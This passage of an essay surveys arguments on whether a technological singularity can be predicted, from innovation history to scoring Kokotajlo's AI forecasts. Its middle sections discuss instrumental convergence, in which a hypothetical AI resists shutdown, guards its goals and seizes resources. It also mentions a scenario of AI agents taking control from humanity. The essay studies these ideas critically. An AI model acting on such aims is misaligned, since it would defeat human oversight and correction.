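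Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He deliberately chose important inventions and described the wrong guesses people made about them, so his examples cannot show how often people guess right. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who discussed the paper, remarked that anyone can have fun collecting failed predictions, though he agreed with Rosenberg. Mokyr thought that people in the mid-twentieth century had plenty of imagination but mostly imagined the wrong things, such as routine space travel and all-powerful central governments, rather than decentralised computing and communication.

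Mokyr did think people could make some negative predictions, for example that a 300-pound insect would not survive if a mutation produced one. He denied that narrowing the possibilities in this way amounts to prediction, though by Nielsen's standard it does. Still, ruling out giant insects does little to help someone predict which insects will evolve.

### The uses of a screwdriver

Mokyr compared Rosenberg's cases to exaptation, the biological term for a trait that evolves under one set of pressures and later serves another function. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2013) bases a general claim about prediction on the same process. He asks the reader to name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door open. It can also be tied to a stick to make a fishing spear, which can be rented out for 5 per cent of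 the catch. He argues that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. He concludes that no algorithm can list them all or, in general, search for a new one.

A later paper, *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024), restates the point by arguing that someone who knows an engine block is being used as a paperweight cannot deduce from this that it can also crack coconuts.

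Kauffman's conclusion does not quite follow from his premises. A computer could print every possible string of letters and spaces, shortest first and then in alphabetical order, and every use that anyone could describe in English would eventually appear. One use for a screwdriver, "Tie to a stick to spear a fish", has 30 characters, so it is one of 27³⁰ (about 9 × 10⁴²) strings of that length. Nearly all the others are gibberish, and many of the rest describe things a screwdriver cannot do. Nobody has a general method for picking out the real uses. Kauffman may therefore be right in practice, but the difficulty is recognising uses, not listing them.

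He also argues that each new thing makes further new things possible. He calls whatever is one step away from what now exists the "adjacent possible". In a beaker containing 1,000 kinds of molecule, it consists of the new kinds that a single reaction can produce. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), which Kauffman wrote with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, applies the idea to swim bladders, the sacs that keep some fish level in the water. Palaeontologists believe that these evolved from the lungs of lungfish, so lungfish made swim bladders possible. Swim bladders then gave other organisms a new place to live, which nobody could have described beforehand.

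*A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014) extends the claim to technology and culture. Rosenberg's history of the steam engine fits this claim well. British inventors built the engine to pump water out of mines. Improved versions powered factories, and then railways and ships. Later the engine drove generators, and their electricity helped make it obsolete.

However, one of Kauffman's own examples suggests that people may be able to see one step ahead. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), he describes a country full of television stations, television sets and "couch potatoes". He asks whether somebody could reasonably have hoped to make money there by inventing the remote control, and answers "Of course". A person who looked at those viewers could see what they lacked, but this would have been much harder to see before anyone had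 invented television.

### Probabilities without a complete list

Rosenberg thought "ignorance" was often a better word than "uncertainty", because people deciding about a new technology lack even slightly informative probabilities for its outcomes. Kauffman gives a reason to think they could not have any. Someone who flips a fair coin 10,000 times knows all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences in advance and can calculate their probabilities. If a treasure is behind one of N doors and nothing else is known, each door has a probability of 1/N. Both calculations require knowing all the possibilities. Nobody knows N for the future of evolution, so Kauffman concludes that nobody can construct probabilities for it. He thinks the economy also produces novelties that nobody can list in advance.

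Forecasters can assign probabilities to the uses of an invention without foreseeing every use. The alternatives must cover every possibility, but one of them can be "something else". For example, a company in the 1960s could have listed five industries in which the laser might matter most 30 years later, given each a probability of 10 per cent, and given the remaining 50 per cent to all other industries.

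There may be evidence for how large that last figure should be. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a historian records the industry in which each of 100 inventions earned the most money, and 12 industries appear only once. The chance that the next invention will earn the most in an industry not yet recorded is then about 12 per cent.

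Ordinary business and medical records can also supply probabilities. Mokyr reports that 70 per cent of new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within 12 months. He meant this to show how hard prediction is, but a shopkeeper who knows nothing else about a new product can use that figure as its probability of failure. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and later for more than 20 conditions, and Rosenberg lists several other drugs with similar histories. Someone with a good record of such drugs could estimate how likely a new one is to acquire further uses without being able to name those uses.

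Kauffman's argument still has some force. Good's method assumes that new observations come from the same source as the old ones, whereas Kauffman thinks each invention changes what is possible. Giving "something else" a probability of 50 per cent also doesn't help anyone decide whether to prepare for a new kind of surgery or for cheap international calls. People can't give a probability to a specific use they haven't thought of, but they can give probabilities to broad classes of use, including a class for unforeseen uses.

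### The horizon that has already arrived

Alexander Chislenko, a contributor to Hanson's 1998 discussion, argued that most people had already reached the limit of prediction. Like Lorrey, he preferred the term "horizon", in his case "Concept Horizon", partly because its position depends on the observer. He wrote that widely published forecasts of population or oil prices might be fairly accurate, but they no longer reflected how civilisation was developing, and nobody had a good model of that. He concluded that the singularity had already arrived for most people, and that the future would look about equally confusing to them but change faster.

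Chislenko thought forecasters made this worse by their choice of what to measure. They first watched population, which for a time followed a hyperbolic curve. When its growth slowed they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He suggested that the trend about to peak gets the most attention because it is then the most exciting, and all of history looks like preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

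S-shaped growth explains how this could happen. A quantity on the standard S-shaped curve gains the most each year when it is halfway to its ceiling. People are most likely to notice it then, and its yearly gains shrink afterward. But Chislenko offered a few examples rather than a test, and computing has since provided evidence against his argument. He expected people to lose interest soon in the quantities they were then watching, but computing power has grown enormously since 1998 and remains central to forecasts of AI.

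### A horizon counted in inventions

If each major invention makes earlier forecasts less reliable, how long a forecast stays reliable may depend on the number of inventions that follow it rather than the number of years. Faster invention would then make forecasts unreliable in fewer years, even if forecasters were as skilled as before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast about how people will use technology has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each major invention. After three inventions its chance of still being right is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, and after four it is about 41 per cent. If a forecast is useful only while it is more likely right than wrong, the horizon is three inventions. With n inventions to the horizon and r inventions a year, the horizon in years is

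H = n/r

With one major invention every five years, the horizon is 3/0.2, or 15 years. With one a year it is three years, and with one a month it is three months.

If the pace is itself increasing, the horizon is closer still, because the second and third inventions arrive sooner than they would at a steady pace. When the pace doubles every D years, the formula becomes

H = D × log₂(1 + (n × ln 2)/(r × D))

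The table uses a horizon of three inventions and, in the last column, a pace that doubles every five years.

| Forecast made | Inventions per year at that time | Horizon if the pace then stays constant | Horizon if the pace keeps doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.2 | 15 years | 8.1 years |
| In 10 years | 0.8 | 3.8 years | 3.0 years |
| In 20 years | 3.2 | 0.94 years | 0.88 years |

In this example, someone planning a power station that takes ten years to build could foresee the conditions on its opening day only if invention kept its present pace. If invention sped up, the period that planners could foresee would shrink. This would feel much like the opaque wall that Vinge described, although no mind in the example is greater than a human one.

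But the horizon might not stay at three inventions. If new products come from combining old ones, the possibilities grow faster than the number of inventions, since 10 inventions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. That could shorten the horizon to two inventions or one, though better forecasting tools could lengthen it.

The calculation also assumes that an invention affects people's lives as soon as it exists. Electric motors and computers took decades to spread through the economy, and if later inventions also spread slowly, the horizon for predicting daily life will shrink less than the horizon for predicting what laboratories produce. A forecaster might then have no idea what laboratories will invent in the next two years but still predict fairly well how most people will travel to work five years from now.

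## The view that broad features can be predicted even if details cannot

The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives the example of a traveller whose location is easier to predict at the end of the journey than an hour into it, as with Yudkowsky on the way to the airport. Several of Vinge's critics think a singularity could be predictable in a similar way. They accept that most of the details can't be predicted, but think people can still work out where events are heading and what will remain impossible.

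### The complaint that "unknowable" ends inquiry

In 1998 Bostrom objected that if the world after superintelligence were totally unpredictable, people could not tell how their present actions would affect it. They would therefore have no reason to steer towards a good outcome, or to build the first superintelligence carefully.

Sandberg complained that many conversations about the singularity stopped at the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might stop at "It is the Will of God". He also thought the idea made people feel helpless, because the event came to look like destiny. Hanson repeated the comparison and called the word "unknowable" a mental block for a great many intelligent people. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

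These complaints are about the belief's effects on people, so they don't show that it is false, but they do give a reason to keep studying the future. If the future is unknowable, the people who study it waste some time, whereas if it is partly knowable and nobody studies it, everyone may lose a chance to avoid a disaster. The second mistake is more worrying because Vinge himself admitted that he had no decisive argument for the strong claim.

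Bostrom quotes Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who accepted that prediction fails but called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for nanotechnology. They recommended learning from experience, paying close attention to the present and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that all of this depends on prediction, because experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and nobody can tell which institutions will be resilient without some idea of the shocks they will face.

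### The track hypothesis

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) makes his own proposal for what people might foresee, the "track hypothesis", which he explains in terms of attractors. An attractor is a state that many different starting points lead to, as rain that falls anywhere in a valley may end up in the same lake. A track is a course of development that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once it has started. The hypothesis is that a civilisation like ours has only one track ahead of it, or a few.

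He illustrates this with a story he calls somewhat ludicrous. Suppose that every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability. Its followers are so zealous that they take over the planet, using drugs and brain implants to win converts. They then turn as much of the universe as they can into whatever they hold sacred, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer. An observer could predict that the universe would end up full of one kind of prayer machine or the other, but not which religion would win or when any of this would happen.

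The argument for the hypothesis, which Bostrom offers only in outline, runs as follows:

1. Advances in science and technology give people, or their successors, more power to make the world match their desires, and a better understanding of how to use it.
2. They also gain the power to change the desires themselves. They will do this according to their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes has one.
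3. The most influential agents hold only a few different desires of the highest order.
4. So the world will tend towards one of a few end states, each containing as much as possible of what one of those desires values.

This argument holds, contrary to the usual assumption, that more powerful technology can make the distant future easier to predict, because accidents and shortages matter less and the wishes of those in charge matter more. Bostrom listed some candidate end states "out of the hat", including the greatest possible pleasure, an average of what people now want to want, deep spiritual experience, maximal reproduction, and a stockpile of useful things such as safety and computing power. He also listed annihilation, which could be an end state even if nobody valued it.

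In 1998 Bostrom applied the idea to superintelligence. He told Vinge that people would give the first one its values. If so, one could argue that predicting the later world only requires working out what values its creators will have. He warned against assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine would rebel and adopt a nobler purpose, since that tendency would at most be a fact about human psychology. He thought a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches was possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

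The forecast rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | If it is false |
| --- | --- |
| Those in control can reshape the world almost as they like | Physical obstacles and other people's resistance decide much of the result |
| They share one set of values | The result is a bargain or a struggle that nobody's values describe |
| Their values stay the same | The world can leave one track for another |
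| The builders make no mistake in giving the machine its values | The world heads for an end state that nobody chose |

Bostrom's confidence in the last assumption seems to have fallen. In 1998 he treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. By 2014, in a passage that Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes, he saw the outlines of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe was the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. If such mistakes are normal, studying the builders' values reveals little about the world they will produce.

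Even if every assumption holds, a forecaster who cannot choose among Bostrom's six candidates can only narrow the future to six worlds, including one with nobody left. Knowing the winning value might not be enough either. Bostrom asks what kind of universe would contain the most pleasure, and nobody knows whether the answer is a few vast minds or countless small ones. The hypothesis also does not specify when the singularity will come, by what route or how fast.

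### Aims that most minds might share

Another argument is that some of what a superintelligence would do may be predictable without knowing its values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom's version starts from the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that many final goals, even very different ones, would lead agents to adopt the same instrumental goals.

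Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will calculate more if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, to improve its own thinking, to invent better technology and to acquire matter and energy for more computers. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would have the same reasons. The claim that machines with different goals would have reasons to use the same means is called the instrumental convergence thesis. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions exceptions, including agents that are easily satisfied and agents that care only about the near future.

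If the thesis is right, forecasters can know something about the form of a singularity without knowing which values will prevail. For example, they could expect superintelligent machines to expand. In 1998 Bostrom was already fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Gallow replies that the thesis conflates what would be useful to have with what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. A machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to take over the world first, since that would delay the milk.

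To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Every complete way the world could go gets a random score, with no kind of world favoured beforehand. For any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But when she has more than two options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and she tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose someone shows her five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a four-in-five chance that she prefers a later prize to the first and so waits. In many situations she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and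 certainly get a third. If the values she places on the three outcomes are all drawn in the same way, the better of the first two beats the third two times out of three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. Playing Russian roulette offers Sia further rounds if she survives, while the safe option ends the game, so a bias towards having more choices can lead her to play. An action can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

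Gallow largely accepts only one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, and Southan, Ward and Semler reject it. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This removes one reason to expect the stable values that the track hypothesis needs. I think the hard case for their view is an agent that plans to rewrite its goals next week, since it still has its current goals when it makes the plan.

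A machine that accepts a rewrite of its goal still has the old goal when it does so, and accepting serves that goal badly. Builders could also give a machine a separate goal of keeping its values.

### How far the convergence goes

Much of the disagreement with Gallow is about what "random" should mean. In an online discussion, Gallow quotes a reader who says that nearly all random goals clearly make control over the future valuable. That is plausible for goals such as making paperclips, because more resources almost always help. But Sia's desires are about complete worlds, including what she does along the way, so she may dislike acquiring resources. A forecaster has to decide which kind of randomness better represents ignorance about a real machine.

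Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of the thesis for agents whose goals concern only final outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that it can bring about. If one option lets an agent bring about everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first, and more likely to under some stricter definitions of power.

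Often, though, neither option gives more power than the other. Tarsney proves this with a pair of options. With four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the rest at one sixth each. The table gives the probability of a good outcome if the agent chooses well.

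| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please (three outcomes good, one bad) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome good, three bad) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the first option and the hard-to-please agent takes the second. Someone who knows only that both want power cannot predict either choice.

The forecast is better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expects to do very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a crowded world where nobody can hope for such power. The track hypothesis has the same weakness because it also works best when one agent or group can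 reshape everything.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a desire for power need not be a desire for catastrophic amounts of it. He would find money useful but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

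Thorstad also disputes a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent that shuts down enters a single state and stays there, while an agent that keeps running can reach many. For any scoring of the states, most ways of shuffling the scores among them favour running. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents will go there. Either engineers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or intelligent agents will notice that its states are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

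Thorstad's deeper point is that real machines do not get their goals at random. There are many ways to harm an old woman crossing the road and only a few ways to help her, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. Training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others. As evidence that it can instil sensible ones, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused. This is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do when pursuing a goal on its own. Tarsney does not claim that real machines will have random goals either. The convergence argument was meant to work without knowledge of a machine's goals, but both philosophers end up needing some.

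### What no technology will do

Nielsen counted ruling out futures as a form of prediction, and asked what even a dominant superintelligence could not do. Some people argued that prediction was pointless because such a superintelligence would achieve anything the laws of physics allow. Nielsen answered that people do not yet know everything those laws forbid, and can find out more without knowing what future machines will look like.

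One of his examples is the speed of light. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. There is no evidence that this is possible and there are good reasons to doubt it, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible too. This would put a firm limit on how fast the effects of a singularity could spread. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so nothing a superintelligence did on Earth today could affect that star for more than four years. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 40 years to get there.

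His other main example is that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Call the two basic states of a particle 0 and 1. The particle can also be in a combination of them, which one can write, leaving out a scaling factor, as 0 + 1. Suppose a machine copies the basic states correctly, so that 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11. In quantum mechanics, what a machine does to a combination is the sum of what it does to the parts, so it turns 0 + 1 into

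00 + 11

But two separate copies of the combination would be

(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11

These are different states, so the machine fails. Two groups of researchers noticed this limit on every future technology in 1982, using facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

Nielsen expected computer science to provide more limits of this kind. Vinge had once suggested, either himself or through a character in a story, that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after a singularity. In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge accepted that some clear goals are not attainable.

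Nielsen admitted that the limits he had listed were "arguably not so interesting". The speed of light, for example, restricts an empire and a democracy equally, so it does not help predict which would arise. He was not sure whether one could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, because such forecasts are difficult even for existing societies.

Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that, if research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Engineers can identify some of these capabilities long before they can build the necessary machines, by calculating from known physics how the machines would behave. The conjecture could be false, since some possible technologies may be too hard ever to develop. Bostrom notes that, even if it is true, having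 a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it. Physics can therefore help predict which technologies a singularity would produce much more than how people would use them.

### Hanson's *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest attempt to predict institutions from physics. Its main assumption is that engineers will learn to copy particular human brains into computers before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. Hanson calls these emulated people "ems" and applies standard economics, physics and social science to work out how they would live, including their wages, cities and families.

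His most important conclusion is that wages would fall to about the cost of keeping an em running. In an invented example, an em accountant earns $30 an hour and the computer that runs her costs $1 an hour. A second copy of her would bring in $29 an hour more than it cost, so people would keep making copies until competition pushed the wage close to $1. Ordinary people could not live on such wages and would have to depend on investments or other property. The same competition favours the best workers, because copying an excellent accountant costs no more than copying a mediocre one. Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand original people, organised into "clans" of copies of the same person.

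Physics helps determine where ems (emulated human brains) live. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human. A tenth of a second to an em, roughly the longest delay that people barely notice in a conversation, would last a ten-thousandth of a second by an outside clock. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can go out and back only if the other person is within 15 kilometres. Ems who wanted to work together comfortably would need to be in the same city, and Hanson expects most of them to live in a few very dense cities.

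Some of these conclusions depend more than others on emulation coming first. The general-purpose AI models of 2026 are not copies of anyone's brain, and if they or their successors reach human level first, Hanson's main assumption fails. His predictions about clans would then fail too, along with most of what he infers about love, religion and retirement, because they rely on ems having human minds. The argument about wages would partly hold, since it needs only workers that are cheap to copy. Competition would still push the price of their labour towards the cost of computing, though software that a company owns would not receive a wage. The limit on distance would apply to any fast minds that needed quick answers from one another.

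The economic conclusions also assume fairly free competition. If a government restricted copying, em wages could stay well above the cost of hardware. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of the futures in which his main assumptions hold, and in at least 5 per cent of all futures. He also thought the age of em might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though to a typical em that would feel like one or two thousand years.

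## The view that detailed scenarios can be forecast, and how recent ones have fared

Hanson worked out a whole society from one assumption about technology and left its date open. Other forecasters start from the present and describe what they expect each year, including details such as the leading companies' revenue and the mood on social media. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that briefly describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a longer scenario that ends with superhuman AI agents able to take control from humanity.

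### One year at a time

Kokotajlo writes his best guess about the next year, treats it as fact to work out what would happen the year after, and repeats the process. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed him about this method and how his first scenario had turned out.

In 2021 Kokotajlo asked what people could do with the language models that already existed. The models predicted text well, so developers could train them to generate it, which gives a chatbot. A chatbot could then write "notes to self" while working out an answer and look things up on the web. Several copies could pass work to one another and check it, an arrangement he called a "bureaucracy". People now call the notes "chain of thought" and the bureaucracies "agent frameworks". His method is much like Kauffman's example of the remote control, where an inventor looks at what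 exists and sees what is one step away. But Kokotajlo took several steps, and each later step depended on earlier ones that had not happened yet.

Kokotajlo never expected every detail to come true. He regards scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which people state the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. Writing a future out in full tests whether it makes sense. A person may dismiss a possibility as crazy, try to tell it as a story, and find that every step follows reasonably from the last, or that the story has plot holes nobody can fix. He also thinks stories stop people from talking past each other. Two people who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff may mean different things by the words, and they would discover this sooner if each described a particular year.

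Someone writing a story may also have to answer a question that nobody has asked. By 2026 in Kokotajlo's story, huge numbers of people were talking to chatbots, so he had to decide how the chatbots would reply when asked whether they had feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny it, that users would find this unsatisfying, and that competition would lead to more interesting answers. Chatbots did deny having feelings at first, but the denials did not last. Anthropic now avoids training Claude to say that it has no feelings, in case the statement is false. But Collier thought Anthropic had acted on principle rather than under market pressure, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably given market forces too much weight.

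A single story covers only one path. The scenario matrix, which Mitchell Porter proposed in 1998, is a way to cover more. This kind of matrix has a cell for each combination of answers to two questions. Combining Vinge's four routes with a fast takeoff, a slow takeoff or none would give 12 cells. The forecaster would have to consider combinations that few people would choose to write a story about, such as a slow takeoff through biological improvement of the brain. But each cell contains very little detail, and a forecaster who has filled in all 12 learns little when one of them happens, because the forecast could hardly have been wrong.

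### Why a story can be useful and almost certainly false

The standard objection to detailed scenarios is the same as for the whole form of a singularity, that each added detail makes it less likely that everything is right. Suppose a scenario contains 20 independent details, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1 per cent.

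But the expected number of correct details is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and there is about an 84 per cent chance that between 14 and 18 will be right. A forecaster who was right only half the time would expect 10, and would reach 14 or more only about 6 per cent of the time. A scenario should be scored item by item because counting correct details separates the good forecaster from the poor one fairly well, whereas both would almost certainly fail if every detail had to be right.

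Item-by-item scores can also mislead. The details of a scenario are seldom independent, because each year builds on the one before. Kokotajlo expected companies to open new chip factories quickly and the chip shortage to ease in 2024. Factory delays counted against both predictions, so the two results are not fully independent evidence about his judgement. The items also differ in difficulty, and a forecaster who predicts only near-certain events can get a perfect score without showing any skill.

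### The score of "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2025 a reader marked everything resembling a prediction in the essay's first three years as right, wrong or in between. The yearly results are below.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
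| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The reader also rated each item's difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on. Every wrong item was rated at least 3, so Kokotajlo's clear mistakes were all about matters on which experts had no settled view.

The marking was rough. The reader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. The decline from 78 to 44 per cent is what one would expect when each guess builds on earlier ones, but few predictions were marked. If two of the seven successes for 2022 had been failures, that year's share would have been 56 per cent.

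The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a comparison for Kokotajlo's 54 per cent. It ends with predictions for the next 12 months and grades them publicly a year later. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits. With the same half credit, Kokotajlo's 35 items score 67 per cent. The two sets of questions differ, and the State of AI Report tried to choose predictions that could clearly fail, whereas some of Kokotajlo's were as vague as "the hype is building". Still, he forecast up to three years ahead and did at least as well as people with the easier task of forecasting one year ahead.

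Kokotajlo's review in 2026 extended the record by two years. In the essay's 2025 section, he had predicted that simply making models bigger would no longer excite people, and that developers would instead let them run for longer, in bureaucracies, before they answered. In the 2026 section, he had predicted that the age of the AI assistant would arrive. Both predictions were close to what happened, though he admitted that he had been lucky with the exact years.

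His explanation of how agents would arrive was wrong. In the 2010s researchers had trained programs to play games at a superhuman level, and he expected companies to produce agents by training language models on games too. His example was Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Companies trained their models on mathematics, coding and web research instead. Cicero, a strong Diplomacy program, appeared in 2022, three years earlier than he had expected one, but it did not lead to the agents of 2025. He had also imagined people playing video games with their assistants. He now says that some "napkin math" would have dissuaded him, because a model needs a great deal of computing power to follow video and companies would earn little from the feature.

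So he was right about the product and roughly right about its date, but wrong about how companies would make it. Anyone who used the essay to choose which companies or research projects to watch would have watched the wrong ones.

### How fast reality is moving through *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains more numbers than the earlier essay, so its authors could compare its pace with that of real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo describe writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, and then checking whether events are roughly following it. If they are, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate how fast, and adjust the timing of their expectations for the remaining years to match. In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

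To get this figure, they gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, until October. Judged by those dates alone, its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

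The results differed a good deal by subject:

- **Coding tests.** On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software, the scenario had the best score rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's sales reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion.
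- **Computing power.** Growth was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that nobody had clearly exceeded the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but companies publish so little about this that they were very unsure.
- **Length of tasks.** METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a coding task can be, in hours of human work, before models fail more than one time in five. This had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, because the published graph contained an error.

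The last result shows that a forecast must be clear to be scored. On the same measurements, reality is either slightly ahead of the forecast or a third behind it, depending on which of two curves counts as the prediction.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown roughly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead gave each subject equal weight, because they are most uncertain about what a given amount of computing will achieve. This reasonable choice made their scenario look worse, producing the range of 58 to 66 per cent from which their headline figure comes.

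The amount by which AI speeds up AI research, which matters most to the rest of the story, received one of the lowest scores, 17 per cent. In a discussion on the website Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasters thought AI was making research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and predicted 1.5 by the end of the year, but later decided that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. The increase was as large as they had predicted, but if they compare the new end point with the old starting point, there seems to have been no progress.

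*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside check, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which put events about a month behind the scenario. A month's delay after six months is about 83 per cent of the scenario's pace, which is better than 65 per cent, but by less than a one-month delay suggests. If the delay kept growing in proportion, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would come between six and seven months late.

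### What the pace implies, and how it changed

In the scenario, AI systems take over all coding at the leading company early in 2027, 21 months after publication, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, these intervals grow to 32 months (21/0.65) and 51 months (33/0.65). This gives the range that Lifland and Kokotajlo reported, from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The other rows apply the same arithmetic to different paces.

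| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The estimate of the pace has since risen. In a note added to their article, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75 per cent as of July 2026 and called the analysis preliminary. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) widened this to "about 70-90%". Part of the reason is that, according to the grader on Second Thoughts, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February and valuations had roughly caught up with it.

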